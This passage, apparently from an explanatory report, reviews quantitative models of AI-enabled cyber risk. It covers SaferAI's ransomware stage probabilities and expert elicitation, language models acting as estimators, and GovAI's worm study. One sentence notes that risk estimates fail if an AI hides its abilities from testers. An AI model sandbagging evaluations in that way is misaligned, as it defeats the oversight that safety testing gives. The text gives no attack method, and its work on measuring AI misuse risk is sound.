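| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 210 |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 179 |
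| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 116 |
| Collecting data | 90% | 104 |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 94 |
| Copying data out | 85% | 80 |
| Locking files | 80% | 64 |

AI can help most at stages where attackers often fail. Raising a stage's chance of success from 50% to 75% multiplies the overall chance by 1.5, while raising it from 90% to 100% multiplies the overall chance by only 1.11. To save work, SaferAI didn't ask its estimators to reconsider stages with a baseline of 85% or more. This is reasonable for any single stage, but four of the nine stages here qualify. If AI made all four certain to succeed, the overall chance would be multiplied by 1.71, and the model would not include this increase.

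Some stages involve more than one method. Suppose there are two, each with an independent 40% chance of working. If the attacker needs both, the stage succeeds 16% of the time. If either is enough, the stage succeeds 64% of the time when the attacker can try both (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) and 40% of the time when the attacker can try only one.

The formula uses the probability of success at each stage given success at all earlier stages, and ignoring that condition can cause a large error. Suppose an attack has six stages, and half of the attackers succeed 90% of the time at each stage while the other half succeed 30% of the time. The overall success rate is 26.6%. Weak attackers tend to fail early, so almost everyone who reaches the sixth stage is skilled, and the success rate at that stage is about 90%. An expert who pictures an average attacker each time would answer 60% for every stage, which gives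 an overall rate of 4.7% and understates the risk by a factor of more than five.

### Setting the baseline

The baseline comes from records of attacks, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. These records seldom cover failed attempts, so SaferAI has to infer much of the baseline. For ransomware attacks on small firms, it starts from about 700 affiliates, which are individuals and gangs who attack with rented ransomware. It assumes that 200 of them are gangs of about ten people and that 40% of those gangs target firms of this size. Of the gangs that do, it assumes that 40% both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves roughly ten gangs, with a range from one under more cautious assumptions to forty under more generous ones.

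SaferAI estimates that each gang makes 200 attempts a year and that each success costs the victim about $815,000. With the 6.4% chance of success from the table, the expected loss is a little over $100 million a year.

These figures imply about 13 successful attacks per gang per year. The records suggest three to six per affiliate, but it is unclear whether an affiliate is a whole gang or one person. Thirteen is too high if it is a gang and too low if it is a person, since a gang of ten should then manage 30 or more. A rough check against ransom payments supports a number near the middle of that range. The model implies that the ten gangs, with 100 members in total, collect about $21 million a year. At the same rate per person, the roughly 3,000 people SaferAI thinks work as affiliates would collect about $600 million. Victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024. But the check covers only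 ransoms, which are a fifth of the damage in the model, and not the recovery costs that make up the rest.

### Linking the factors to test scores

To estimate what AI changes, an estimator infers the factors from risk indicators, which are measurable quantities such as test scores. SaferAI looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, or sets of tests, and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

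For each factor, estimators answer questions such as how often attackers would succeed at a given stage if they used an AI that could reliably solve a particular task but nothing harder. Repeating the question for increasingly hard tasks gives a curve that converts test scores into values for the factor. Nine human specialists made the estimates for ransomware attacks on small firms, and a language model playing five expert roles made them for the other eight scenarios.

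Some of these links are closer than others. BountyBench includes break-ins through public-facing software, which is much like the first stage of the ransomware attack. SaferAI ties the size of a ransom to Cybench because its puzzles include cryptography, but concedes that the two are probably not closely related. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters for phishing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which also proposes Bayesian networks for this kind of estimate, lists CyberSecEval 3 as a benchmark that does. SaferAI considered CyberSecEval 3 but didn't use it.

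Placing a real AI on the scale is also hard. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI had came from OpenAI's o3, which found five of the flaws. These were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in SaferAI's ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then treated o3 as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, whose ranks add up to 105. o3 therefore gets credit for twelve tasks that it failed and none for three much harder ones that it solved.

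### Running the simulation

Every estimate comes with a range. For probabilities, SaferAI fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose height at *p* is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α + β), so α = 6 and β = 4 give a mean of 60%. Doubling both parameters keeps the mean the same but narrows the curve.

Quantities such as damage have no natural upper limit, so SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a beta distribution rescaled to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*, with its peak at *m*. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If there could be anywhere from 1 to 55 gangs and the most likely number is 10, the mean is 16. An estimator who multiplies most likely values instead of means will understate any quantity whose range extends further above the peak than below it.

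SaferAI joins the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each arrow shows that the probabilities of one quantity depend on the value of another. Arrows run from the test scores to the factors, and from the factors to the total. A Monte Carlo simulation draws random values for the uncertain inputs many times. Each run fixes the AI's test scores, picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the factors together. SaferAI used 100,000 runs for its language-model estimates of ransomware attacks on small firms.

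Using one expert per run keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 100 actors and a 20% success rate, while another expects 50 actors and a 10% success rate. If every actor makes one attempt, they predict 20 and 5 successes, an average of 12.5. Mixing their estimates at random would give an average of 11.25, partly because some runs would combine the higher number of actors with the lower success rate.

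The resulting range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average annual loss, but not how much worse a bad year could be. Suppose sabotage of an electricity grid has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $5 billion. The expected annual loss is $50 million, and the simulation would produce figures scattered around that amount, none of them representing the $5 billion loss. To estimate the 1-in-200-year loss, an insurer has to add a layer that randomly draws the number of successful attacks in a year and the damage from each. It should probably also replace the PERT distribution for damage, since a curve with a fixed maximum can't have the heavy tail that cyber losses seem to have. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks and recommend modelling the tail separately.

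### Dividing up the increase

In the opening example, AI raised the expected loss from $40 million to $99 million. The part due to the higher success rate depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the success rate before the other factors adds $20 million, while changing it after them adds $33 million. Taking logarithms solves this, because it turns the product into a sum:

| Factor | With AI ÷ without AI | Natural logarithm | Share of the rise |
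|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1.20 | 0.182 | 20.1% |
| Attempts per actor | 1.25 | 0.223 | 24.6% |
| Chance of success | 1.50 | 0.405 | 44.7% |
| Damage per success | 1.10 | 0.095 | 10.5% |

Higher volume (actors and attempts combined) and the higher success rate each account for about 45% of the rise, and greater damage accounts for about 10%. SaferAI calculates its shares using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. When the figures are in logarithms, every order gives the same contribution, so the shares match those from the table's method. If AI lowers a factor, that factor's share is negative.

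These shares show which factors AI changed most, but those aren't necessarily the factors a defender should spend money on. Halving any factor would halve the $99 million, even damage, which hardly rose. If good backups are the cheapest way to halve a loss, firms should buy them. The shares are more useful to an AI developer, whose safeguards can at most remove the risk that the AI added. Removing AI's effect on the success rate would save $33 million, and removing its effect on damage would save $9 million.

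### What the nine models found

SaferAI compared its baseline with two levels of AI. The first was roughly the best available in late 2025, and the second could solve the hardest tasks SaferAI had selected from both benchmarks. Late-2025 AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, where the estimators thought AI would help criminals research their targets and write personal messages. The more capable AI raised the risk further. The attackers' skill didn't predict how much they gained from AI.

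No single factor explained the increases. A factor that contributed a lot in one scenario could contribute little in another, or even decrease. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, because the estimators expected fear of detection or a lack of infrastructure to limit how many attacks gangs attempted.

Among the stages that determine an attack's chance of success, AI had the most influence on five: getting in, running code, gaining privileges, spreading, and the final damage. For small-firm ransomware, this finding is largely a result of the method, because SaferAI asked its estimators to reconsider only the stages with baselines below 85%, which were these same five.

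SaferAI also looked for signs that AI lets attackers shift to larger victims. It found no clear sign in ransomware, where successful attacks rose sharply against small firms but only modestly against large ones. The evidence on electricity companies was mixed, because more capable AI drew relatively more attackers to large companies, but successful attacks rose more against small ones.

In almost every scenario, the range of possible losses widened as AI improved. With late-2025 AI, the language model's estimates of annual losses from small-firm ransomware run from $9 million to $1.7 billion, excluding the lowest and highest 5% of results. With the more capable AI, they run from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Although the range widened in dollars, the ratio of its top to its bottom fell from about 200 to about 96. By contrast, the tails of the human experts' estimates grew heavier as the AI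 improved.

The most likely total for small-firm ransomware with late-2025 AI is $103 million, almost the same as the baseline, but comparing the two doesn't show how much AI added because they were calculated differently. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. Multiplying the best guesses for late-2025 AI gives about $260 million.

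SaferAI calls its results illustrative and advises against using the numbers directly for decisions without further validation. It thinks the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. They may be unreliable for those questions too, because in two scenarios the models probably got the direction of change wrong.

### Why risk seemed to fall

With late-2025 AI, the expected loss fell for espionage by a leading state and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts explained their estimates by arguing that these AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. Small effects like these compound, so if each of eight factors drops by 5%, their product drops by 34%.

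The argument is plausible for an attacker trying out a new tool, but skilled hackers can stop using a tool that gets in their way. SaferAI's calculation assumes that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, which rules out that choice.

The other cause is that estimators can accidentally lower the mean by giving a narrower range than the baseline. Suppose the baseline range for the number of gangs is 1 to 55, with a most likely value of 10 and therefore a mean of 16. An estimator decides that AI will raise the most likely value by 20%, to 12, and gives a range of 6 to 18. The mean then falls by 25%, to 12, only because the new range leaves out the high values. SaferAI found that its language-model estimators often narrowed the range in this way, even though it had shown them the baseline ranges.

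The same distortion may have hidden some of the uplift in the other seven scenarios. Estimators could avoid it by stating how many times larger or smaller AI would make a factor. Multiplying every baseline draw by that ratio would preserve the distribution's long upper tail.

### When factors rise and fall together

Like frequency and severity, the four factors can safely be multiplied as averages only if they are independent. For two uncertain quantities, the average of the product is

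E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where E means the average, and the covariance, Cov, is positive when *X* and *Y* tend to be high at the same time. Murray and colleagues say that they don't measure the covariance between the number of actors and the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the AI-assisted attack from the opening example has either 80 or 160 actors and a success rate of either 10% or 20%, with each value equally likely. The averages are still 120 actors and a 15% success rate. In the last row, the number of attempts is also either 15 or 35 and the damage is either $165,000 or $275,000, which again leaves the averages unchanged.

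| How the factors move | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|
| Independently | $99 million |
| Actors and success rise together | $110 million |
| Success falls as actors rise | $88 million |
| All four factors rise together | $164 million |

The covariance could be negative if AI brings in many unskilled newcomers who fail more often. It seems more likely to be positive, because the factors share a large source of uncertainty, namely how well test scores predict what an AI can do in a real network. If the scores understate that ability, attackers will probably be more numerous, faster and more successful than estimated. Linking every factor to test scores captures the effect of a higher score, but not this shared error. Murray and colleagues similarly note that every model will underestimate the risk if testers fail to bring out an AI's full abilities or the AI hides them.

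Differences between actors cause a similar error even when every input is known exactly. Take the 100 actors without AI, and suppose half of them make 30 attempts each with a 15% success rate, while the rest make 10 attempts each with a 5% success rate. The average actor still makes 20 attempts and has a 10% success rate, but the number of successes rises from 200 to 250, and the expected loss rises from $40 million to $50 million. An estimator can avoid this error by averaging the success rate over attempts instead of over actors.

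### Fixed defences and open access

SaferAI holds defences fixed in its models, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Fixed defences may be a realistic assumption for a few months, but it is a strong one for a whole year. In the opening example, if firms improved their defences enough to bring the success rate back to 10%, the expected loss with AI would be $66 million instead of $99 million. That is still well above the original $40 million, because attackers would be making more attempts and doing more damage with each successful one.

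The models also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI. SaferAI suggests that later versions could multiply by the chance that an attacker gains full access. That chance should apply only to the uplift, because attackers without access could carry on as before. If 60% of attackers got access, the expected loss would be $40 million plus 60% of the extra $59 million, or about $75 million. Multiplying the whole $99 million by 60% would give only $59 million. With perfect safeguards, the same method would give zero, although the expected loss would still be $40 million.

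## Getting estimates from experts and language models

Many of the numbers in an attack model come from judgement because there are no records of, for example, how often a ransomware gang would succeed with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Experts tend to be overconfident, to stay close to the first number they see and to shift their estimates toward those of their group. Expert elicitation is a structured way of questioning experts that aims to reduce these errors.

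### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes it for conservation scientists. Each expert first studies the questions and answers them alone. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers under code names and asks what could make the true value high or low. After the discussion, the experts answer again in private, and an analyst combines the second set of answers. The experts don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and reveal where they have read a question differently.

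For a quantity such as the number of gangs, each expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies within the range. Experts give the extremes first because people who start from a best guess tend to stay near it.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst rescales their ranges to the same level before comparing them. If *L* is the lowest value, *B* the best guess, *U* the highest value, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the confidence wanted, the new range runs from B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (U − B) × S/C. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 gangs, with a range of 6 to 20 and 60% confidence. At 90% confidence the range becomes 4 to 25. The rule is rough, because if the expert's beliefs followed a bell curve, the 90% range would be almost twice as wide as the 60%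 range, not one and a half times. Hemming and colleagues use the rule mainly to let experts compare answers, and experts can change their new ranges in the second round.

One of their examples, about the density of starfish on an Australian reef, shows how much the discussion can help. In the first round, every expert but one answered 0.5 or less, and the other expert's much higher answer pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true value of 0.14. Taking the median of the first answers would also have removed most of the error, but an outlier is sometimes right, and without the discussion nobody would have heard that expert's reasons.

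### Combining the answers

The simplest approach gives every expert equal weight. Hemming and colleagues average the lower bounds, the best guesses and the upper bounds separately. Suppose one expert puts an attack's chance of success between 5% and 15%, and another puts it between 60% and 80%. The averaged range is 32.5% to 47.5%, which neither expert finds plausible. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps both views and gives a range from roughly 5% to 80%. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the bounds did worse in tests on data from 73 elicitation studies, but keep it because it is simple. SaferAI's simulation draws one expert at random for each run, which amounts to averaging the distributions.

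When each expert gives a single probability, an analyst can average either the probabilities or their log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose one expert gives an attack a 1% chance of success and another gives it 20%. The average probability is 10.5%. The log-odds are −4.60 and −1.39, and their average is −2.99, which converts back to a probability of 4.8%. If a successful attack would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $10.5 million by the first method and $4.8 million by the second.

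Averaging log-odds gives small probabilities much more influence. If the first expert said 0.1% instead of 1%, the average probability would barely move, to 10.05%, but the log-odds method would give 1.6%. An answer of exactly zero would force the result to zero, whatever the other expert said. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, deals with this by trimming extreme answers before taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging log-odds.

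Suppose one expert puts an attack's chance of success at 1% and another puts it at 20%. Averaging the probabilities gives 10.5%, while averaging the log-odds and converting back gives about 4.8%. The better method depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, the chance of success is 10.5%, and an insurer that used 4.8% would charge less than half of what it should. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same underlying rate with some error, because estimates of small probabilities tend to be off by a multiple rather than by a fixed number of percentage points.

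Cooke's method (1991) gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, so about one true answer in ten should fall below the 5th or above the 95th. If nine out of 20 do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tries. The method weights each expert by multiplying a score for calibration by a score for narrow ranges, and it can drop experts with very poor calibration. Suppose one expert estimates a 1% risk and another estimates 20%. If the first gets three times the weight of the second, the combined estimate is 5.75%. With the weights reversed, it is 15.25%.

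Questions used to test experts have to resemble the ones they will be asked to estimate, which is hard to achieve for AI attacks. An analyst could write some test questions from unpublished insurance claims, but an expert who knows last year's phishing rates may still be wrong about AI next year. SaferAI gave its experts calibration exercises, then weighted all the experts equally.

### SaferAI's two panels

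Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, first tried the protocol on a single probability, that criminals attacking a large American company manage to create and deploy their malware. Of the 20 experts they invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those for misreading what was asked. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI, then re-estimated it for five levels of AI, each defined by the ability to solve a harder Cybench puzzle. Their estimates were 30–35% for the AI of early 2025 and 40–65% for an AI that could solve the hardest puzzles.

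The experts worked in two groups, and discussing the fourth puzzle moved the groups' estimates further apart. The average rose from 52% to 58% among the three remaining experts in one group and fell from 34% to 33% among the two in the other. The higher group reasoned that many gangs lack technical skill, so a capable AI would help them a great deal. The lower group reasoned that real malware work is messier than the puzzles. The five experts supplied something closer to two independent opinions than five, because the members of each group agreed so closely by the end.

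The full study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered every uncertain factor in ransomware attacks on small firms. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. In each round, each specialist estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. This one scenario took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

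That is a lot to ask of experts, since Hemming and colleagues plan for at most 20 to 30 questions over two to six weeks. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) found that SaferAI's experts had left 13% of the spaces for reasons blank. Some experts also seem to have answered carelessly. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

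SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as people who know that their colleagues disagree arguably should. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. The expert at 0.08 was about as sure of unusual answers as of ordinary ones, which could reflect overconfidence or knowledge that the others lacked. A correlation of 0.8 does not prove accuracy, because hard questions scatter everyone's answers and widen everyone's ranges, and the whole group may be wrong.

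The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that two probabilities can differ by at most 100 percentage points, while an estimate of the number of gangs has no upper limit.

### Language models as estimators

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the five expert personas. The prompts had it consider the skills that a benchmark task requires, give a first range, check for overconfidence and then give a final estimate. SaferAI tested this method on the ransomware scenario that the human experts had already estimated. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and always within 15%. Its quantities were up to 70% lower, and its five personas varied less than the nine experts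 did. Because the quantities are multiplied together, if the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage are each 50% too low, the total is 87.5% too low.

Lorenz and Fritz reran both of SaferAI's panels with two other language models. (Fritz is also an author of the full SaferAI study.) The ransomware panel took about 11 minutes with each model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. Both models again came close to the human experts on probabilities. On quantities, they disagreed with each other more than GPT-5.1 disagreed with the humans. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI, with the total number of attempts worked out from them:

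| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

SaferAI concluded that language models tend to give conservative estimates of quantities, but that is probably true only of some models. Switching from one of the two models to the other multiplies the estimated total number of attempts by 19. The models' written reasons don't help an analyst choose between them, because the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement, appear about equally often in both.

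Some of the disagreement between the language models and the human experts came from a badly worded question. SaferAI's briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five personas on each language model started from 30% of that, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz made the question clearer, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. Since $165,000 is exactly 70% less than $550,000, the same confusion may well explain the largest gap in SaferAI's own comparison. Either figure can be used, but the higher one has to be multiplied by the payment rate, or the estimate of ransoms will be more than three times too high.

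Here the second round made the results worse. One Claude Opus persona started from the intended figure and estimated $575,000. After the first-round summary described that estimate as an outlier, the persona's estimate dropped to $275,000.

Changing the persona also varies the estimates less than changing the language model does. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the second round, the figures were 0.5 and 4.4. Using several language models and keeping the first-round answers therefore gives an estimator a wider range of opinion.

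### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz also asked the language models to predict how well an AI agent had scored on a hacking benchmark, given the scores of other agents. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about five percentage points on average. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so an analyst should widen such ranges before using them in a simulation. Predicting a score is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do, because the other agents' scores reveal much of the answer.

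Forecasting tests cover a wider range of subjects. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives early results from ForecastBench, which grades probabilities by their average squared error, so lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, scored 0.096 and the general public scored 0.121. Leading language models from 2024 scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts and 0.136 when they couldn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a projection that language models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The paper leaves open whether skill on short, well-defined questions carries over to vaguer, long-range ones. Most questions in an attack model are even harder to grade, because they concern rates that nobody observes.

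Testing a language model on old questions can overstate its forecasting ability, because its training data may contain the answers. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) avoided this problem in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* by having four recent models forecast all 104 matches before they were played. Even when the models made the same predictions, they differed in the quality of their bets and the accuracy of their self-assessments.

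Averaging predictions from several language models helps less when the models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlated errors among three older models on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, although the answers to some were public before the models' training ended. Averaging five estimators with independent errors cuts the variance of the error to 20% of a single estimator's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 68%, which is equivalent to averaging about one and a half independent estimates.

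### One question or fifty

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who reviewed SaferAI's pilot, doubts that multiplying narrow estimates is the best way to estimate total damage. In a public exchange with the SaferAI team, Roger proposed giving experts a detailed description of an AI and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The total can change as more attackers take up a profitable attack, heavy losses lead firms to spend more on defence, the easiest victims run out and governments possibly step in. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for these changes, whereas a fixed formula includes only the factors its designers thought of.

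SaferAI also argued that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger thinks this is a bad reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree with how the attack model combines the answers, and that disagreement doesn't show up in the model's estimate.

Jakub Krys, who co-wrote SaferAI's study, replied that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently. If they had to estimate the total, they might each imagine a different attack, and nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the risk or about the scenario. A single total also doesn't show which stage of an attack contributes most. Krys conceded that the biggest drawback of SaferAI's models is probably that they treat the behaviour of attackers and defenders as fixed, but he wasn't confident that direct estimates would handle this better.

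There is little evidence for preferring either narrow or broad questions. SaferAI's case for narrow ones rests partly on three studies from 1988 to 1996, which found that they produced more accurate answers but which the team admits may not apply to this kind of model. Its own panels give mixed support. Two of the seven experts in the pilot misread a narrow question, and the ransom question confused the language models. Broad questions would probably cause more confusion, but narrow ones don't guarantee that everyone has the same scenario in mind.

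Asking experts directly is at least practical. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities. The study had five times as many specialists as SaferAI's panel, but nobody can check either panel's answers against events.

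The accuracy of an estimate built from narrow questions depends on whether the errors are independent. If ten factors are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. A direct guess would probably be further off than that for something as unfamiliar as the yearly damage from one type of ransomware, so narrow questions would be more accurate. But if all ten errors go in the same direction, perhaps because the experts overrate the AI, the product is wrong by a factor of about 58.

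Roger is right that the missing reactions could be large. In the earlier example, letting all four factors rise together increased the expected loss from $99 million to $164 million. But no study has shown that experts allow for such effects when they estimate a total. It would be sensible to ask the same experts both kinds of question, which SaferAI would like to do but hasn't yet had the time or money to do. A direct estimate at each level of AI would add only five questions to the existing fifty. Half the panel could answer them first and half last, to show whether the narrow questions influence the total. If the product came to $100 million and the direct estimates centred on $300 million, the facilitator could ask the experts to explain the difference. Their answers might reveal a factor that the attack model lacks, or a mistake in their own totals.

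## A worked case: AI-assisted computer worms

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, so its author doesn't have to break into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, estimates how much more damage worms would do if AI helped people write them. Halstead and Righetti asked the same people to estimate both the separate factors and the total, which SaferAI had wanted to do but hadn't. They count only economic damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. They leave out espionage, damage to physical equipment and worms that rewrite themselves as they spread.

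### The conditional question

Halstead and Righetti argue that by far the hardest part of a destructive worm to make is what they call an elite exploit, code that can take control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. Their main evidence comes from 2017, when someone leaked elite exploits built by the US National Security Agency. Within about two months, North Korea released the WannaCry worm and Russia released NotPetya, both using the leaked code. Individual hackers often released worms between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, but they no longer seem able to.

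The question is how much the expected damage from worms would rise if a study at the end of 2025 found that AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, build such a component in three months of full-time effort. The default assumption is that anyone can download the AI and that it has no safeguards.

Because the question is conditional on the capability existing, people who disagree about the pace of AI can still answer it. A forecast must also account for the probability that the capability will exist. If the capability would add $5 billion a year in losses and has a 20% chance of existing in a given year, it adds $1 billion to that year's expected loss.

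### What past worms cost

Halstead and Righetti put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. They rely mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight firms to an estimated $7.3 billion in revenue lost by companies further down the supply chain. In 2026 dollars, the total is about $12.4 billion. It may be too high, because customers who can't buy from one firm may buy from a rival or buy later, or too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where about three quarters of the infections occurred. A cruder method, which starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, gives a global total of $2.6 billion.

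There is less evidence about the cost of WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti get about $1 billion by scaling up an estimate of £6 million for English hospitals, and an upper bound of about $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as one from NotPetya. The British health department put the health service's costs at £92 million. If the world economy lost the same share of its output as the health service lost of its budget, the two British figures imply global damage of $4.4 billion and $68 billion respectively. Estimates for older worms are also uncertain. Those given for the SoBig worm at a 2003 congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

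Both of the 2017 worms could have done much more damage. A researcher found a switch in WannaCry that stopped most of the harm after seven hours, and NotPetya's authors had aimed it at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti compare several ways of estimating a worst case:

| Assumption | Damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 4 more hours | $21 billion |
| WannaCry spreads for 8 more hours | $210 billion |
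| WannaCry spreads for 13 more hours | $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5% of GDP | $408 billion |
| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers | $25 billion |
| Three worm scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's | $85–193 billion |

The WannaCry figures assume that infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours and that damage grows in proportion. In practice, a worm would run out of new machines to infect, and defenders would disconnect theirs. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest adds less damage. The $25 billion figure looks like a mistake, because replacing 100 million computers at the assumed $500 each would cost $50 billion.

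Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case worm in 2017 would have caused about $100 billion in damage. For a worm today, they give a range of $10 billion to $150 billion when discussing damage but use $1 billion to $150 billion when applying the survey answers. If damage follows a lognormal distribution with 5% of outcomes below the range and 5% above it, lowering the bottom of the range from $10 billion to $1 billion reduces the mean from $54 billion to $39 billion.

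### Calculating the risk

The model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to leading states. For each class it multiplies capability, the chance that an attacker in the class could build a destructive worm within a year, by willingness, the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release a worm if able to. Capability has two parts, because an attacker has to build the hardest component and then do the remaining work. These are Halstead and Righetti's own median estimates without further AI progress, with the product worked out from them:

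| Attackers | Can build the hardest component | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professionals working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Groups of about ten | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Leading states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

If *pᵢ* is the chance of an attack from class *i*, the chance of at least one attack from any class is

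1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

which comes to 4.2% a year. With mean damage of $39 billion, the expected annual loss is about $1.6 billion. This covers only the first major worm of the year, because that worm might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

The scenario raises one figure in the table directly, the 0.1% for professionals working alone, which becomes 25%. The effect on the total depends on what else AI changes:

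| What AI changes | Chance of a major worm | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of lone professionals can build the hardest component | 5.8% | $0.6 billion |
| All groups and states can build it too | 9.7% | $2.1 billion |
| AI also does the rest of the work for all of them | 29.6% | $9.9 billion |

In Halstead and Righetti's simulations, the increase is roughly $1–10 billion a year, and the two larger changes also give increases in that range. The last row is plausible because an AI that could build the hardest component would probably help with the easier parts.

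The model handles large classes of attackers badly. There may be 10,000 to 100,000 professionals working alone, and once it is nearly certain that at least one is willing, the willingness figure is about the same whether five are willing or a hundred. Suppose 2% of these professionals could build a complete worm (25% × 8%). The chance that at least one willing hacker is also capable is about 10% if five are willing and 87% if a hundred are, but the model gives about 2% in both cases. Halstead and Righetti concede that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better. The historical record suggests that few are willing, because individuals released only about one destructive worm a year from 1998 to 2005, although far more of them were capable of it.

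### Where the respondents disagreed

Halstead and Righetti ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered. In December and January, 13 superforecasters and only four experts answered. The respondents never discussed their answers with one another, so the survey had no equivalent of the second round in SaferAI's procedure. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study.

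The second wave asked about capability and willingness over a full year. Nearly everyone thought that some individual hackers would be willing to release a destructive worm, but they disagreed about organised groups and states. The last row applies the formula to each column's median answers, including those on capability:

| Chance that at least one is willing | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
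|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of about ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Leading states | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| **Chance of a major worm in a year** | 4% | 38% | 26% |

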